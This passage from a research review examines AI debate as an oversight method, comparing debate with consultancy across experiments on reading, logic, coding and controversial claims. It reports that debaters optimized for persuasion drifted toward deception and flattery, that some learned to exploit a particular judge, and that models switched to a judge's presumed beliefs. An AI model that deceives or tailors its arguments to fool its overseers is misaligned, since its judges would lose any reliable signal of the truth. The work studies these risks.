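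The gain in accuracy looks modest beside the increase in debating skill. By the Elo formula, winning 82.5% of matches corresponds to a lead of about 270 points. Around the average accuracy of 77%, a rise of 4 percentage points widens the gap between the ratings of the correct and incorrect sides by only about 40 points. The comparison is rough because Arnesen and colleagues decided each match by the judge's average confidence over two debates with the sides swapped, which exaggerates the lead. Even so, training seems mostly to have made the model more persuasive on both sides, with a slightly larger gain when it argued for the correct answer.

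Judge accuracy rose with the debater's skill on harder questions as well as easy ones. When allowed to choose a side before its training on verdicts, the debater chose the correct answer 66% of the time. The judge was right in 82.5% of debates on the questions the debater got right and 65.7% of debates on the others, so truth kept some advantage even where the debater's first choice was wrong.

### Evolved strategies and a replication

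Another way to make a debater more persuasive is to change its instructions. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) began with 35 short instructions in seven families, including rational argument, flattery, emotional appeal and deception. One read "You use data to help your argument" and another "You lie". Models following these instructions debated one another, the lower-rated half of each family was discarded, and a language model wrote variations on the rest. This continued for 20 generations, with Qwen 2.5 models of 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

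For comparison, the researchers evolved a second population in which each pair of strategies scored points when the judge reached the correct answer. These strategies often did better on the questions used during evolution. On new questions, the strategies evolved only to win usually did as well or better, and their accuracy dropped less between old and new questions. The advantage was clearest when there were few questions to learn from. But with 100 questions and the 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy dropped slightly less for the strategies evolved for truth.

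Reedi and colleagues also found a strong correlation (r = 0.892) between a strategy's Elo rating and judge accuracy. This result comes from the smallest model on only ten questions, so it is weak support for the idea that persuasion favours the truth. It also includes a group of deliberately bad strategies, such as using incoherent arguments. Such a strategy would both lose debates and confuse the judge, which would strengthen the correlation without being evidence about skilled debaters. The wrong answer was the next option on QuALITY's list, whether or not anyone had found it tempting.

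In a run with the same model and 100 questions, rational strategies led for most of the 20 generations, but deceptive ones overtook them by the end. Reedi and colleagues warn against optimizing for persuasion alone because it can encourage deception.

In *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, Fleming reran Khan and colleagues' published code for about $60, with GPT-4-Turbo in every role. The judge answered 33 of 40 questions correctly after a debate (82.5%) and 16 without help (40%). A model that had read the story answered 34 correctly (85%). The replication confirms that debate helps on this task, at least with the original code and a small sample. Fleming did not optimize the debaters, so the replication does not test whether persuasiveness helps.

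### How much of the gain comes from quotations

In a reading test, a debater can become more persuasive by finding better passages to quote. If the story contains more good evidence for the correct answer than for the wrong one, that skill will help the correct side more, even if the debater hasn't become any better at exposing lies.

Khan and colleagues tested the value of quotations by running debates with quotations only, with the debaters' own arguments only, and with both. The judge was least accurate with arguments alone, because the debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone, so adding the debaters' own arguments to the quotations helped the debater with the wrong answer on balance.

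The debaters' behaviour also supports this. Stronger debaters used more verified quotations and fewer invented ones. Of the 16 human judges who filled in a questionnaire, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. In 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the debater with the correct answer had chosen its quotations badly, which was the most common cause of error. Arnesen and colleagues' model nearly doubled the number of words it quoted as it learned to win.

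Rebuttals seem to have contributed much less. Arnesen and colleagues tested this with "double consultancy", in which two consultants argue for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches, and the judge reads both. Accuracy was 75%, against 77% for real debates. Judges were also as accurate after one round, before either debater could reply to the other, as after two. Khan and colleagues likewise got their best results from model judges after one or two rounds.

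The original argument for debate holds that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The QuALITY results support a narrower claim, that a true answer is easier to support with quotations than a false one. OpenAI similarly thought that the correct digit was easier to support with pixels than a wrong one.

Training against an opponent may still improve a debater, even if the judge gains little from the rebuttals. Arnesen and colleagues also had an untrained GPT-4o judge their models. The debaters that did best with the original judge also did best with GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98), but for consultants the correlation was only 0.51. By the end of training, 98% of what the consultants quoted in their second speech had already appeared in their first. The consultants seem to have learned what worked on one particular judge, while the debaters seem to have learned what works more generally. One possible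 reason is that an empty speech looks worse beside an opponent's well-supported one.

### Why trusting judges make consultancy look worse

Khan and colleagues' model judge was 22 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, but part of that difference arose because the judge tended to agree with consultants. Arnesen and colleagues report that this judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. In their own experiments, GPT-4-Turbo agreed with consultants 72% of the time before any consultancy training, although half of the consultants were defending the wrong answer.

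If half of the consultants argue for the correct answer, a judge that sides with 90% of all consultants can be right at most 60% of the time. At best, it agrees with every correct consultant and 80% of the incorrect ones, which makes it right in 100% of the first half of cases and 20% of the second. In a debate, the judge has to reject one side. The table compares debate with consultancy across the experiments.

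| Who argued | Judge | Debate | Consultancy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | 84% | 74% | 10 points |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | 78% | 80% | −2 points |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-16 (Khan and colleagues) | People | 88% | 78% | 10 points |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-16 (Khan and colleagues) | Untrained model | 76% | 54% | 22 points |
| GPT-4-Turbo, not optimized (Fleming) | Untrained GPT-4-Turbo | 82.5% | 65% | 17.5 points |
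| Llama 3 8B, all training stages (Arnesen and colleagues) | Calibrated GPT-4-Turbo | 77% | 68% | 9 points |

Fleming's judge was right in 39 of 40 cases when the consultant argued for the correct answer and in 13 of 40 when the consultant argued for the incorrect one. These average to the 65% in the table, although Fleming reports 57.5%. The two largest differences come from experiments with untrained model judges. When people or a calibrated model judge, the difference is at most 10 points.

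Debate's advantage over consultancy shrinks further when consultancy gets some of debate's other benefits. Arnesen and colleagues had the judge assess a consultant for each answer separately, then combined the verdicts to correct for a judge that trusts all consultants too much. This raised accuracy from 68% to 72%, and showing the judge both consultants' speeches together raised it to 75%. Hearing both sides and comparing them directly therefore accounted for 7 points of the 9-point difference between debate and ordinary consultancy.

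The downward trend in consultancy also depends on the judge. With a calibrated judge, Arnesen and colleagues found no relationship between a consultant's skill and the judge's accuracy. The fall that Khan and colleagues saw may thus reflect how easily GPT-4-Turbo went along with a single speaker. Their model judge still picked the correct side in 76% of debates, so the truth advantage measured there remains. But consultancy's decline is now weaker evidence that debate is the safer way to use persuasive models.

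### What the title claims

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* reports results on one reading task, so its title is broader than its evidence. The "more truthful answers" in the title are the judge's, because the experiments measured the judge's accuracy, not the proposer's.

In the paper itself, Khan and colleagues limit their claim more carefully, to "one domain" and to debates in which the debaters can show the judge verified evidence. Without such evidence, they write, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different version of the story, and the judge would be unable to find out. They expect other subjects to need their own kinds of evidence, such as experimental data in physics. A scientific dispute might draw on a whole literature instead of one short story, and a model may make correct claims that it can't trace to any source a judge could check.

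They also point out that their debaters were trained with human feedback to be honest, so the results may not carry over to deceptive models. GPT-4 was bad at lying in Michael and colleagues' experiment, which gives this concern some support. All the debaters in the 2023 and 2024 experiments are also much less capable than current models, which may be better both at finding the right passage and at explaining it away.

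The result depended on hiding the story from the judge. In earlier trials, Khan and colleagues let the judge see everything the debaters saw, and on most of the tests the judge did better without the debate.

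## Experiments in which the judge sees the same material as the debaters

The link between persuasive skill and accurate verdicts was found in debates about stories that the judge could not read. Valentine, who worked on those experiments with Khan, pointed out that they had tested the link only on QuALITY and said he would like to see it tested elsewhere. In his view, it would count against debate if a much stronger model debated in front of a GPT-4 judge, with everyone seeing the same material, and the judge did no better than it would alone on questions where the stronger model has a large lead. Debate would then have failed to pass on the stronger model's knowledge.

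When the judge sees the same material as the debaters, the gap between them is in reasoning. If persuasive skill helps the true side more than the false side in general, and not only when there is a text to quote, truth's advantage should grow with debater skill here too.

### Nine tasks, with and without a hidden text

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues ran debates on nine sets of questions, with 128 questions from each. Every question had two possible answers, one of them correct.

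| What the judge could see | Question sets |
|---|---|
| Less than the debaters | QuALITY; BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles); GPQA (graduate-level science) with an expert's explanation that only the debaters could read |
| The same text | GPQA without the explanation; MMLU (school and college subjects); TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular falsehoods); PrOntoQA (artificial logic problems); GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) |
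| The same text and picture | MMMU (college-level questions with images) |

The debaters were copies of Google's Gemini Pro 1.5. The judge was either the same model or one of three weaker ones. Debates lasted three rounds, with a limit of 150 words per turn. In each round, each debater wrote four versions of its argument, and Gemini Pro 1.5 picked the most persuasive.

Judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy on all three types of task, although the paper's main text and its appendix disagree on whether the difference on the picture questions was significant. Kenton and colleagues themselves call consultancy a weak baseline, because half the consultants argue for the wrong answer. A harder test is whether debate beats the judge answering on its own. The results for the questions where everyone saw the same text were mixed:

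| Judge | Accuracy after debate, compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Higher (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Lower |

Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from the debates, and Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself, so it had the same reasoning ability as the debaters. Kenton and colleagues therefore give most weight to the two judges of intermediate ability, which showed a small benefit or none. Because four judges were tested, a p-value of 0.037 for one of them is weak evidence. On the picture questions, which only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge, the difference between debate and direct answering was again not statistically significant (p = 0.11).

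The result was clearer when the judges could not see the article. Every judge except Gemma 7B then did better with a debate than without one, though all four did best when they could read the article.

Kenton and colleagues suspected that the comparison was unfair to debate and suggested giving judges some practice. Developers train and test language models on answering questions directly, and a model may have judged few debates.

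### Persuasiveness and the truth advantage

To look for a trend across debaters, Kenton and colleagues rated five: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, and Gemini Pro 1.5 with and without best-of-4 sampling. Gemini Pro 1.5 judged 512 one-speech debates between them, and each debater received one Elo rating for defending correct answers and another for defending incorrect ones.

All five debaters did better when defending the correct answer. On the questions with a hidden text, this advantage grew slightly with a debater's overall rating, and judge accuracy also rose. On the questions without a hidden text, ratings and judge accuracy varied little between debaters, and the advantage showed no clear trend.

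A flat line could mean that persuasive skill helps both sides equally, or that the judge mostly decided on its own. Kenton and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, since a judge that can see everything depends less on what the debaters tell it. A judge that has already decided will give the same verdict whether a debater is strong or weak, which would also explain why the ratings were so close together. In that case, much of the advantage may come from what the judge already knew.

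The result is harder to interpret because the judge, Gemini Pro 1.5, was at least as capable as every debater it rated. Ratings from the weaker Gemini Pro 1.0 looked broadly similar, except that Gemma 7B did relatively better.

Best-of-4 sampling seemed to raise Gemini Pro 1.5's rating without making the judge significantly more accurate. In the main experiments, judge accuracy also did not fall substantially when debaters wrote one version of each argument instead of four. Kenton and colleagues call this a mildly negative sign, since best-of-N sampling is supposed to stand in for training. They also call it a mildly negative sign that the number of rounds had no significant effect.

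A smaller follow-up by other researchers, which looked only at GSM8K, also found that more persuasive debaters did not make judges more accurate. They generated 100 wrong answers with worked solutions to set against correct ones, and ran one-turn debates with seven debaters and four judges. Debate was slightly better than consultancy, but it did not consistently beat the judge working alone.

The rankings from this follow-up suggest that persuasiveness had little to do with mathematical skill. GPT-4o was one of the strongest models in the group, yet the two Llama judges ranked it last of the seven, GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked it sixth, and GPT-4o itself ranked it fifth. Both GPT judges ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo first, and a Llama 2 judge ranked the larger Llama 2 model first. The researchers took this as some evidence that judges prefer debaters similar to themselves. If debaters win because their style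 is familiar to the judge, training on the verdicts would reward that style, and there is no reason to expect higher-rated debaters to be better at mathematics or the truth advantage to rise with ratings.

### Training the judge

George's study, *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates*, trained its judge to predict the correct answer from debates on 500 questions. The judges in the earlier studies had no such training. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten answers per question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the most plausible of the nine wrong answers, then one copy of GPT-4o argued for that answer and another argued for the correct one.

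The experiment compared the trained judges with "blind" judges trained on the same 500 questions without the debates, because training alone might improve a model's answers. After training, the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini judges were each about 6 percentage points more accurate with debates than their blind counterparts. An untrained GPT-3.5 judge was no more accurate than the blind judge with any of the debaters.

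Besides training the judge, this experiment used tempting wrong answers. When a question offered several wrong answers, Kenton and colleagues had paired the correct answer with a random one, which a judge can often dismiss without help. Debate has more room to help the judge when the wrong answer is tempting.

Accuracy also rose with the debaters' Elo ratings, as premise 1 predicts. No other experiment with a reasoning gap showed this trend. But the judge had been trained on debates by GPT-4o, and a reader pointed out that its accuracy might have been lower on weaker models' debates only because they were less familiar. George replied that the debaters' ratings stayed about the same with an untrained judge. That supports the ratings but doesn't answer the objection about accuracy, and he accepted that a similar graph could be drawn with the same problem. Best-of-4 sampling also didn't significantly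 raise GPT-4o's rating, so the trend comes from comparing different models and doesn't show what happens when one model is optimized to persuade.

When the judge and debaters were the same model, debate helped GPT-4o mini but not GPT-3.5, and the result for GPT-4o was not significant. Debate therefore seems to help a trained judge only when the debaters have knowledge it lacks.

### Letting the debater choose its side

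All these experiments assign each model a side. When a model chooses its own side, a weak judge may reward it for honest mistakes. Kenton and colleagues examined this risk with two further formats. In open consultancy, the consultant argues for the answer it prefers. In open debate, one debater argues for its preferred answer and an opponent must defend the other.

For this analysis, the researchers reused existing debates and consultancies. They selected the consultancies in which the assigned answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly, and in each debate they identified the debater whose assigned answer matched it. The model's direct answer was correct on 84% of the questions where everyone saw the same text and 71% of the picture questions.

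Judges in open consultancy tended to agree with the consultant whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, they agreed less often with the debater's chosen answer. This made them somewhat less accurate when that answer was correct, but much better at noticing when it was incorrect.

The judge's overall accuracy can hide the value of having an opponent. Suppose a model is right on 84 of 100 questions and the judge always agrees with it. The judge is 84% accurate, but right and wrong answers earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing. Now suppose, with invented numbers, that an opponent makes the judge accept 80% of the right answers and only 50% of the wrong ones. Accuracy falls to about 75%, but a right answer is now 30 percentage points more likely to win than a wrong one, so training can favor right answers.

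Open debate was no more accurate overall than open consultancy on any type of task. It was more accurate only when the stronger model was wrong, and those are the cases oversight is meant to catch. The experiments did not test how truth's advantage changes as debaters become more persuasive, because the debaters were always Gemini Pro 1.5.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May 2026, lets both participants choose their positions. A proposer writes a solution, and a critic decides whether to agree with it. After they exchange speeches, the judge rules on whether the solution is correct. The comparison is open consultancy, in which the proposer argues for its solution without a critic.

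The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver has to infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new one. Answers to both kinds of task can be checked exactly. The judge saw the full problem and solution, and was always weaker than the debaters.

The main measure is macro-F1, the average of the judge's scores on correct and incorrect solutions. Each score, called F1, combines precision and recall. For correct solutions, precision is the share of the judge's "correct" verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of correct solutions that the judge approves. The formula is:

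F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If 60.8% of the solutions are correct and the judge approves every solution, its accuracy is 60.8%. Its F1 is 0.756 for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.378.

A researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected to the choice of measure. Macro-F1 tends to be higher for judges whose verdicts are evenly balanced, and consultancy pushes judges towards approval, so debate might score higher even if the judges in both settings were guessing. The objection is sound in principle, because when half the solutions are correct, a judge that approves 50% at random has a macro-F1 of 0.50, while one that approves 90% at random has about 0.40.

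Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026, *When does debate help a weak judge?*) replied to this objection on their post by reporting two other measures, plain accuracy and balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct solutions approved and the share of incorrect ones rejected, which is 50% for any judge that guesses. The table shows the change from consultancy to debate in percentage points.

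| Debater and judge | Task | Macro-F1 | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | ARC-AGI-2 | +14.0 | +10.8 | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | ARC-AGI-2 | +15.7 | +10.9 | +13.1 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | +7.6 | +14.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | +1.3 | +1.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | +0.6 | −0.7 |

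On every measure, the same three pairings benefited and the other two did not. With simpler instructions for the judge, the Qwen3.5-122B gain in macro-F1 shrank to 7.3 points.

The difference between how often judges approve correct solutions and how often they approve incorrect ones is similar to the truth advantage, and it changes by twice the gain in balanced accuracy. For the first three pairings, the critic increased this difference by 26 to 29 percentage points, mostly because judges rejected wrong solutions that they had approved in consultancy.

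*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* explains the split with two conditions. The critic must classify solutions better than the judge does when the judge sees only the problem and the solution, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of repeating them. Both conditions held for the three pairings that benefited and neither held for the other two. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge at classifying solutions, and the weaker Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better than its judge.

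For the second part, the researchers reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts and recorded whether the judge had worked through the problem itself. The judges that benefited had worked through it in 78% to 100% of these transcripts, whatever the format. The gpt-oss judge had done so in 67% to 82% of the consultancy transcripts but only 16% to 31% of the debate transcripts. When a critic was present, it mostly summarized the two positions.

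A debater that checks solutions better than it writes them is not enough for debate to help. The debater did so in all five pairings, including the two where debate failed to help. But there were only five pairings, and both parts of the condition always held or failed together, so the results can't show whether each part is necessary.

A later result makes the second part less certain. The Qwen3.5-35B judge, which worked through the problem in nearly every reviewed debate, had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop is expected, because critics make mistakes on harder problems. Elasky and colleagues still conclude that the judge was probably "just rubber stamping" a better classifier much of the time, although it was instructed to verify the solution itself.

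They also added mathematics problems, where the objection to macro-F1 is stronger. For Qwen3.5-122B and its judge, debate raised macro-F1 by 15.5 points over consultancy but balanced accuracy by only 6.3. For the gpt-oss pairing, macro-F1 rose from 0.682 with consultancy to 0.746 with debate, but the same judge had scored 0.750 when it saw only the solution and no speeches. In that case, adding a critic did little more than reverse the drop caused by hearing only one side.

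These experiments don't measure the slope, because nobody optimized the debaters to persuade and the critic never had to defend a position it thought was wrong. The researcher who questioned macro-F1 also said that the format sounded more like a grader with extra scaffolding than adversarial debate. The experiments show that a stronger model's criticism can raise the truth advantage when everyone sees the same material, but not whether it would still do so if the critic were rewarded for winning.

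### Debate against cooperation

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, report a much worse result for debate. They asked two pairs of strong models expert-level multiple-choice questions and kept the 620 that exactly one model in the pair answered correctly. The pairs were GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The questions came from GPQA, from SuperGPQA, which covers 285 graduate disciplines, and from Humanity's Last Exam, which was written to test the limit of what AI systems can answer. The judges were two small models, GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 4B.

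In the debates, each model defended its first answer for five rounds. In the cooperative procedure, called disagreement resolution, the models looked for the exact point where they disagreed, and either could adopt the other's answer. After up to five turns, the judge gave a final answer.

| Procedure | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Both models' arguments, written independently | 57.0% |
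| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| First answer of the stronger model in each pair | 64.6% |

The rise from 19.6% to 49.2% is only weak evidence for debate. Without a debate, the judge had to choose among all the options, whereas guessing between the two debated answers would be right half the time.

There are several reasons to doubt that comparing 49.2% with 62.1% is fair. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow instructions and reason reliably, while debate is meant for models that might not. The judge also has almost no influence under cooperation. The two models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and when they did, the GPT-4o mini judge adopted their answer 605 times out of 607. The 62.1% therefore mostly measures how often two honest models reach the right answer through discussion. A judge that always chose the stronger model's first answer would have done slightly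 better, though it would need to know which model was stronger.

To address this last point, Jiang and colleagues reran the comparison on a subset of questions where each model was right about half the time. Disagreement resolution still beat debate in 11 of 12 combinations of models, judge and question set. It averaged about 59% across the twelve, so it did more than defer to the stronger model. Debate averaged about 42%.

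The comparison is reasonable for models that are trying to be right, and for those models cooperation looks better. It doesn't show which procedure is safer with a model that is trying to win. A dishonest model could use its turns to persuade the other model to abandon a correct answer, and the judge would then approve the result. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure is as vulnerable to dishonest models as debate is.

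Unfairness to debate does not account for how badly the debates went, though. The judges did better with two independent arguments than with five rounds of rebuttal. On Humanity's Last Exam, debate accuracy was between 33% and 44% for all four combinations of models and judge. If the judges always chose one of the two debated answers, the wrong answer won most of those debates, so the truth advantage was negative.

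The choice of questions may partly explain this. The honest side in these debates was sometimes defending a lucky guess on a multiple-choice question near the limit of the model's ability. A model may be unable to explain why such a guess is right, while its opponent can give plausible but mistaken reasoning for a wrong answer.

These debaters used no best-of-N sampling, so the experiment doesn't directly measure the slope. Debate did better against cooperation when the judge was stronger, even though it is designed for weak judges. In further tests with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, cooperation beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judge for each question set, while debate led by about 3 points with the stronger judges.

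### Why a disputed inference is harder to judge than a quotation

When debaters quote a story, a program can confirm that the quoted words appear in it. The judge still has to interpret the passage, but a judge who has never seen the story can do that by ordinary reading. A disputed step in an argument has no comparable check. The judge has to work out whether it follows, and the experiment assumes that the judge reasons less well than the debaters.

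Debates on PrOntoQA, a set of logic problems, show how a judge can pick the wrong answer. Each problem gives facts, such as "Fae is a cat," along with rules, and asks whether a statement like "Fae is not herbivorous" is true. The debaters defend two chains of reasoning, one correct and one with "is" changed to "is not" or the reverse. Kenton and colleagues read 12 of these debates in which Gemini Pro 1.5, their strongest judge, had picked the wrong chain. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error of its own. Often the honest debater had correctly identified the flaw, but the judge failed to use that information.

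In Khan and colleagues' reading experiments, by contrast, the most common cause of a wrong verdict was that the honest debater had chosen poor quotations. A more skilled debater chooses better ones, which directly improves the judge's accuracy. In the logic debates, only one of 12 wrong verdicts came from poor debating. A more skilled debater could have done little about the other 11, except perhaps explain the flaw more simply. This seems the most likely reason why the truth advantage rises with skill in the reading experiments but not in the logic debates.

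The honest debater faced more obstacles on TruthfulQA, where Kenton and colleagues read another 12 wrong verdicts. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose a reading that made its own answer true. In two, it got an inattentive judge to focus on only part of the question. One dispute depended on a fact that nobody in the debate could verify.

Some arguments point to evidence that the judge can check, much like a quotation. A critic can claim that a program fails on a particular input, and the judge can trace what the program does with that input. On ARC-AGI-2, a critic can point to a square where the proposed rule gives the wrong colour. Finding the input or the square may take more ability than the judge has, but checking it takes much less. That helps explain how Gemini 3 Flash, which solved only 12.5% of the puzzles alone, could reach a macro-F1 of 0.906 when judging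 solutions with a critic's help. The judge still needs some minimum ability to check claims. The judges that gained nothing from debate sometimes got the arithmetic wrong when they tried to verify a claim.

Access to facts does not always help either. In *limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, judges knew nothing about the subject of the debate, but some could query an oracle a limited number of times. The failure rate of judges with the oracle was up to 7.5 percentage points higher than that of judges who could check nothing. The quote tool in the reading experiments has no such limit, since it checks every quotation.

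In the prime-counting example, the rules force the debaters to halve the dispute every round, which brings it closer to something the judge can check. The experiments with language models had no such rule, and their later rounds added almost nothing. Kenton and colleagues found that one round worked as well as three. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the critic's opening statement accounted for the whole gain in the pairings that benefited.

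## How the judge's biases and prior beliefs affect who wins

In the logic debates that Kenton and colleagues read in 2024, the honest debater often pointed out the flaw and the judge picked the wrong side anyway. The harm from such mistakes depends on whether they affect both debaters equally.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose an attentive judge picks the correct answer in 80% of debates, which gives truth an advantage of 60 percentage points. If the judge's attention lapses in four debates out of ten and those verdicts are coin flips, accuracy falls to 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50% = 68%, and the advantage falls to 36 points. If attention lapses in nine debates out of ten, accuracy is 53% and the advantage is 6 points. Lapses shrink the advantage but don't reverse it, because coin flips help both sides equally. A model trained on these verdicts would still learn to favour correct answers,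 though slowly, and the developer could compensate by collecting more verdicts.

Imagine a judge who always pays attention but gets every dispute about compound growth wrong and every other dispute right. With untrained debaters, compound growth decides one debate in ten, so the judge is right 90% of the time. A debater defending a wrong answer wins if it can make compound growth the deciding issue, and training on verdicts will reward it for doing so.

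| Debates decided by compound growth | Judge accuracy | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 80 points |
| 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| 70% | 30% | −40 points |

The judge is the same in all three rows. Collecting more verdicts from it wouldn't help, because it would repeat its mistakes. The honest debater can try to keep compound growth out of the discussion, so the result also depends on which side has more control over what they discuss.

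### Biases that either side can use

Model judges systematically favour longer arguments and answers in a particular position, and some seem to favour debaters that resemble themselves. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, found that speaking order also affects their verdicts. Claude 3.5 Haiku judged debates between four more capable models. In one format, both debaters wrote at the same time; in the other, the second debater read the first one's speech before replying and had the last word.

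Each pair of models held 290 debates in the second format and took turns going first, so a fair judge should have given the second speaker about 145 wins. In every pairing except o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the second speaker won far more often than chance could explain. The experiment can't separate the benefit of reading the opponent's speech from the benefit of speaking last.

Word limits, swapped answers and simultaneous speeches remove much of the effect of these biases. The judge's prior beliefs are harder to deal with because they favour the same answer however the designers arrange the debate.

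### What debaters believe and what is true

Carro and colleagues were mainly interested in the debaters' own beliefs. Lying means saying something one believes to be false, but experiments on questions with known answers record only which answer is correct, not which one each debater believes. A debater defending the wrong answer may believe it, and might then argue for it as well as its opponent argues for the truth.

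To study belief separately, Carro and colleagues used questions without an agreed answer, such as moral dilemmas and whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They asked each debater model for its view five times, then asked again in different words. They kept the 145 of 300 questions on which all four models were consistent. Then every model debated every other, arguing both positions on each question.

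All four models had higher Elo ratings when they defended their own view. In consultancy, models also persuaded the judge more often when they argued for what they believed.

Arguments that models wrote against their own views won fewer debates than arguments for those views, but a version of GPT-5 rated them as clearer and more relevant. It also found that they offered more evidence and attacked the opponent more. GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments that one model had written for opposite sides of the same question, without knowing which side the model believed. Carro and colleagues suggest that the explanation may be similar to one for people, who find lying demanding and often tell longer, more elaborate stories when they lie, but they are unsure whether this applies to AI systems.

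Carro and colleagues take the win rates as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but the judge's beliefs could also explain the result. On a typical question, the judge, Haiku, picked the same side in about 85% of the debates, regardless of which models were arguing, and they infer that its prior beliefs played a substantial part. If Haiku shared most of the debaters' views, which seems likely for models trained in similar ways, then a debater defending its own view was usually defending Haiku's as well. That debater would have won more often even if believing its position didn't help it argue.

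If debaters win more often when they defend what they believe, that helps the truth only when their beliefs are correct. Suppose two copies of a model debate, and the copy defending what the model believes wins 60% of the time. In Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiments, Gemini Pro 1.5 correctly answered 84% of the questions where the judge and debaters saw the same text. At that rate, the correct side would win 0.84 × 60% + 0.16 × 40%, or about 57% of debates. On a subject where the model's beliefs were correct only 40% of the time, the correct side would win 48%.

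The models also adjusted their positions to suit the judge. Before some debates, Carro and colleagues let a model choose its side after reading a description of a judge who probably disagreed with it. In one case, a model that put duty ahead of retribution was told to expect a vindictive judge who favoured vigilante justice. Models often switched to the judge's presumed side, but they rarely abandoned their own view when they had no description. Haiku judged the debates without playing the person described, so the experiment can't show whether switching helped the models win. Still, a model that chooses sides this way will defend a judge's false beliefs as readily as true ones.

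### Judges who start with a false belief

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) studied judges who disagreed about the facts before the debate began. The researchers used claims about COVID-19, a topic on which many people hold strong and opposing views, from a collection that experts had checked against scientific articles. After a language model removed unsuitable claims, the researchers selected 121 hard-to-assess claims by hand. The human judges held either mainstream or skeptical beliefs, and some of the model judges played personas with similar beliefs. The researchers also tested model judges on claims about climate change.

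Rahman and colleagues found that debate worked better than consultancy, and that model judges with personas were more accurate than both human judges and models without personas. A later experiment, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), reproduced only some of these results.

The study covered ten developments in science and technology that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. For each topic, the researchers wrote one true and one false general belief, along with ten pairs of more specific claims. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft have never existed is likely to believe that American policy on them in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research, not an existing market. No subject experts checked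 the claims.

Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair of specific claims, taking three turns each of at most 100 words. Judges chose a claim before and after the debate. About half of the judges began with the true general belief and half with the false one, so the experiment could measure how often debate corrected people and how often it misled them.

The study had 507 participants in five conditions. Those who judged a debate on their own favoured the false claims beforehand and the true ones afterwards, with accuracy rising from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Another group read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a related claim with 58.4% accuracy, which was not significantly above chance. In consultancy, accuracy was effectively unchanged, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

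People in the debate group happened to start 10 points below those in the consultancy group, so they had more room to improve. Each test also compares a group with its own starting point, which doesn't by itself show that debate beats consultancy. The two groups' final accuracies differed by about 9 points.

Verdicts were more often correct when judges were confident. Of all the verdicts people gave alone or before a group discussion, 61.3% were correct, compared with 74% of those given with a confidence of 75 or more out of 100.

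The results for model judges were mixed. In one set of tests, the researchers gave the models no beliefs and simply asked for a verdict before and after the debate:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |
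| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

The larger models could evidently answer most of the questions correctly without debate, so debate could improve their accuracy only a little. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell after consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6% (p = 0.041). Two other small open models became less accurate after debates, but not significantly.

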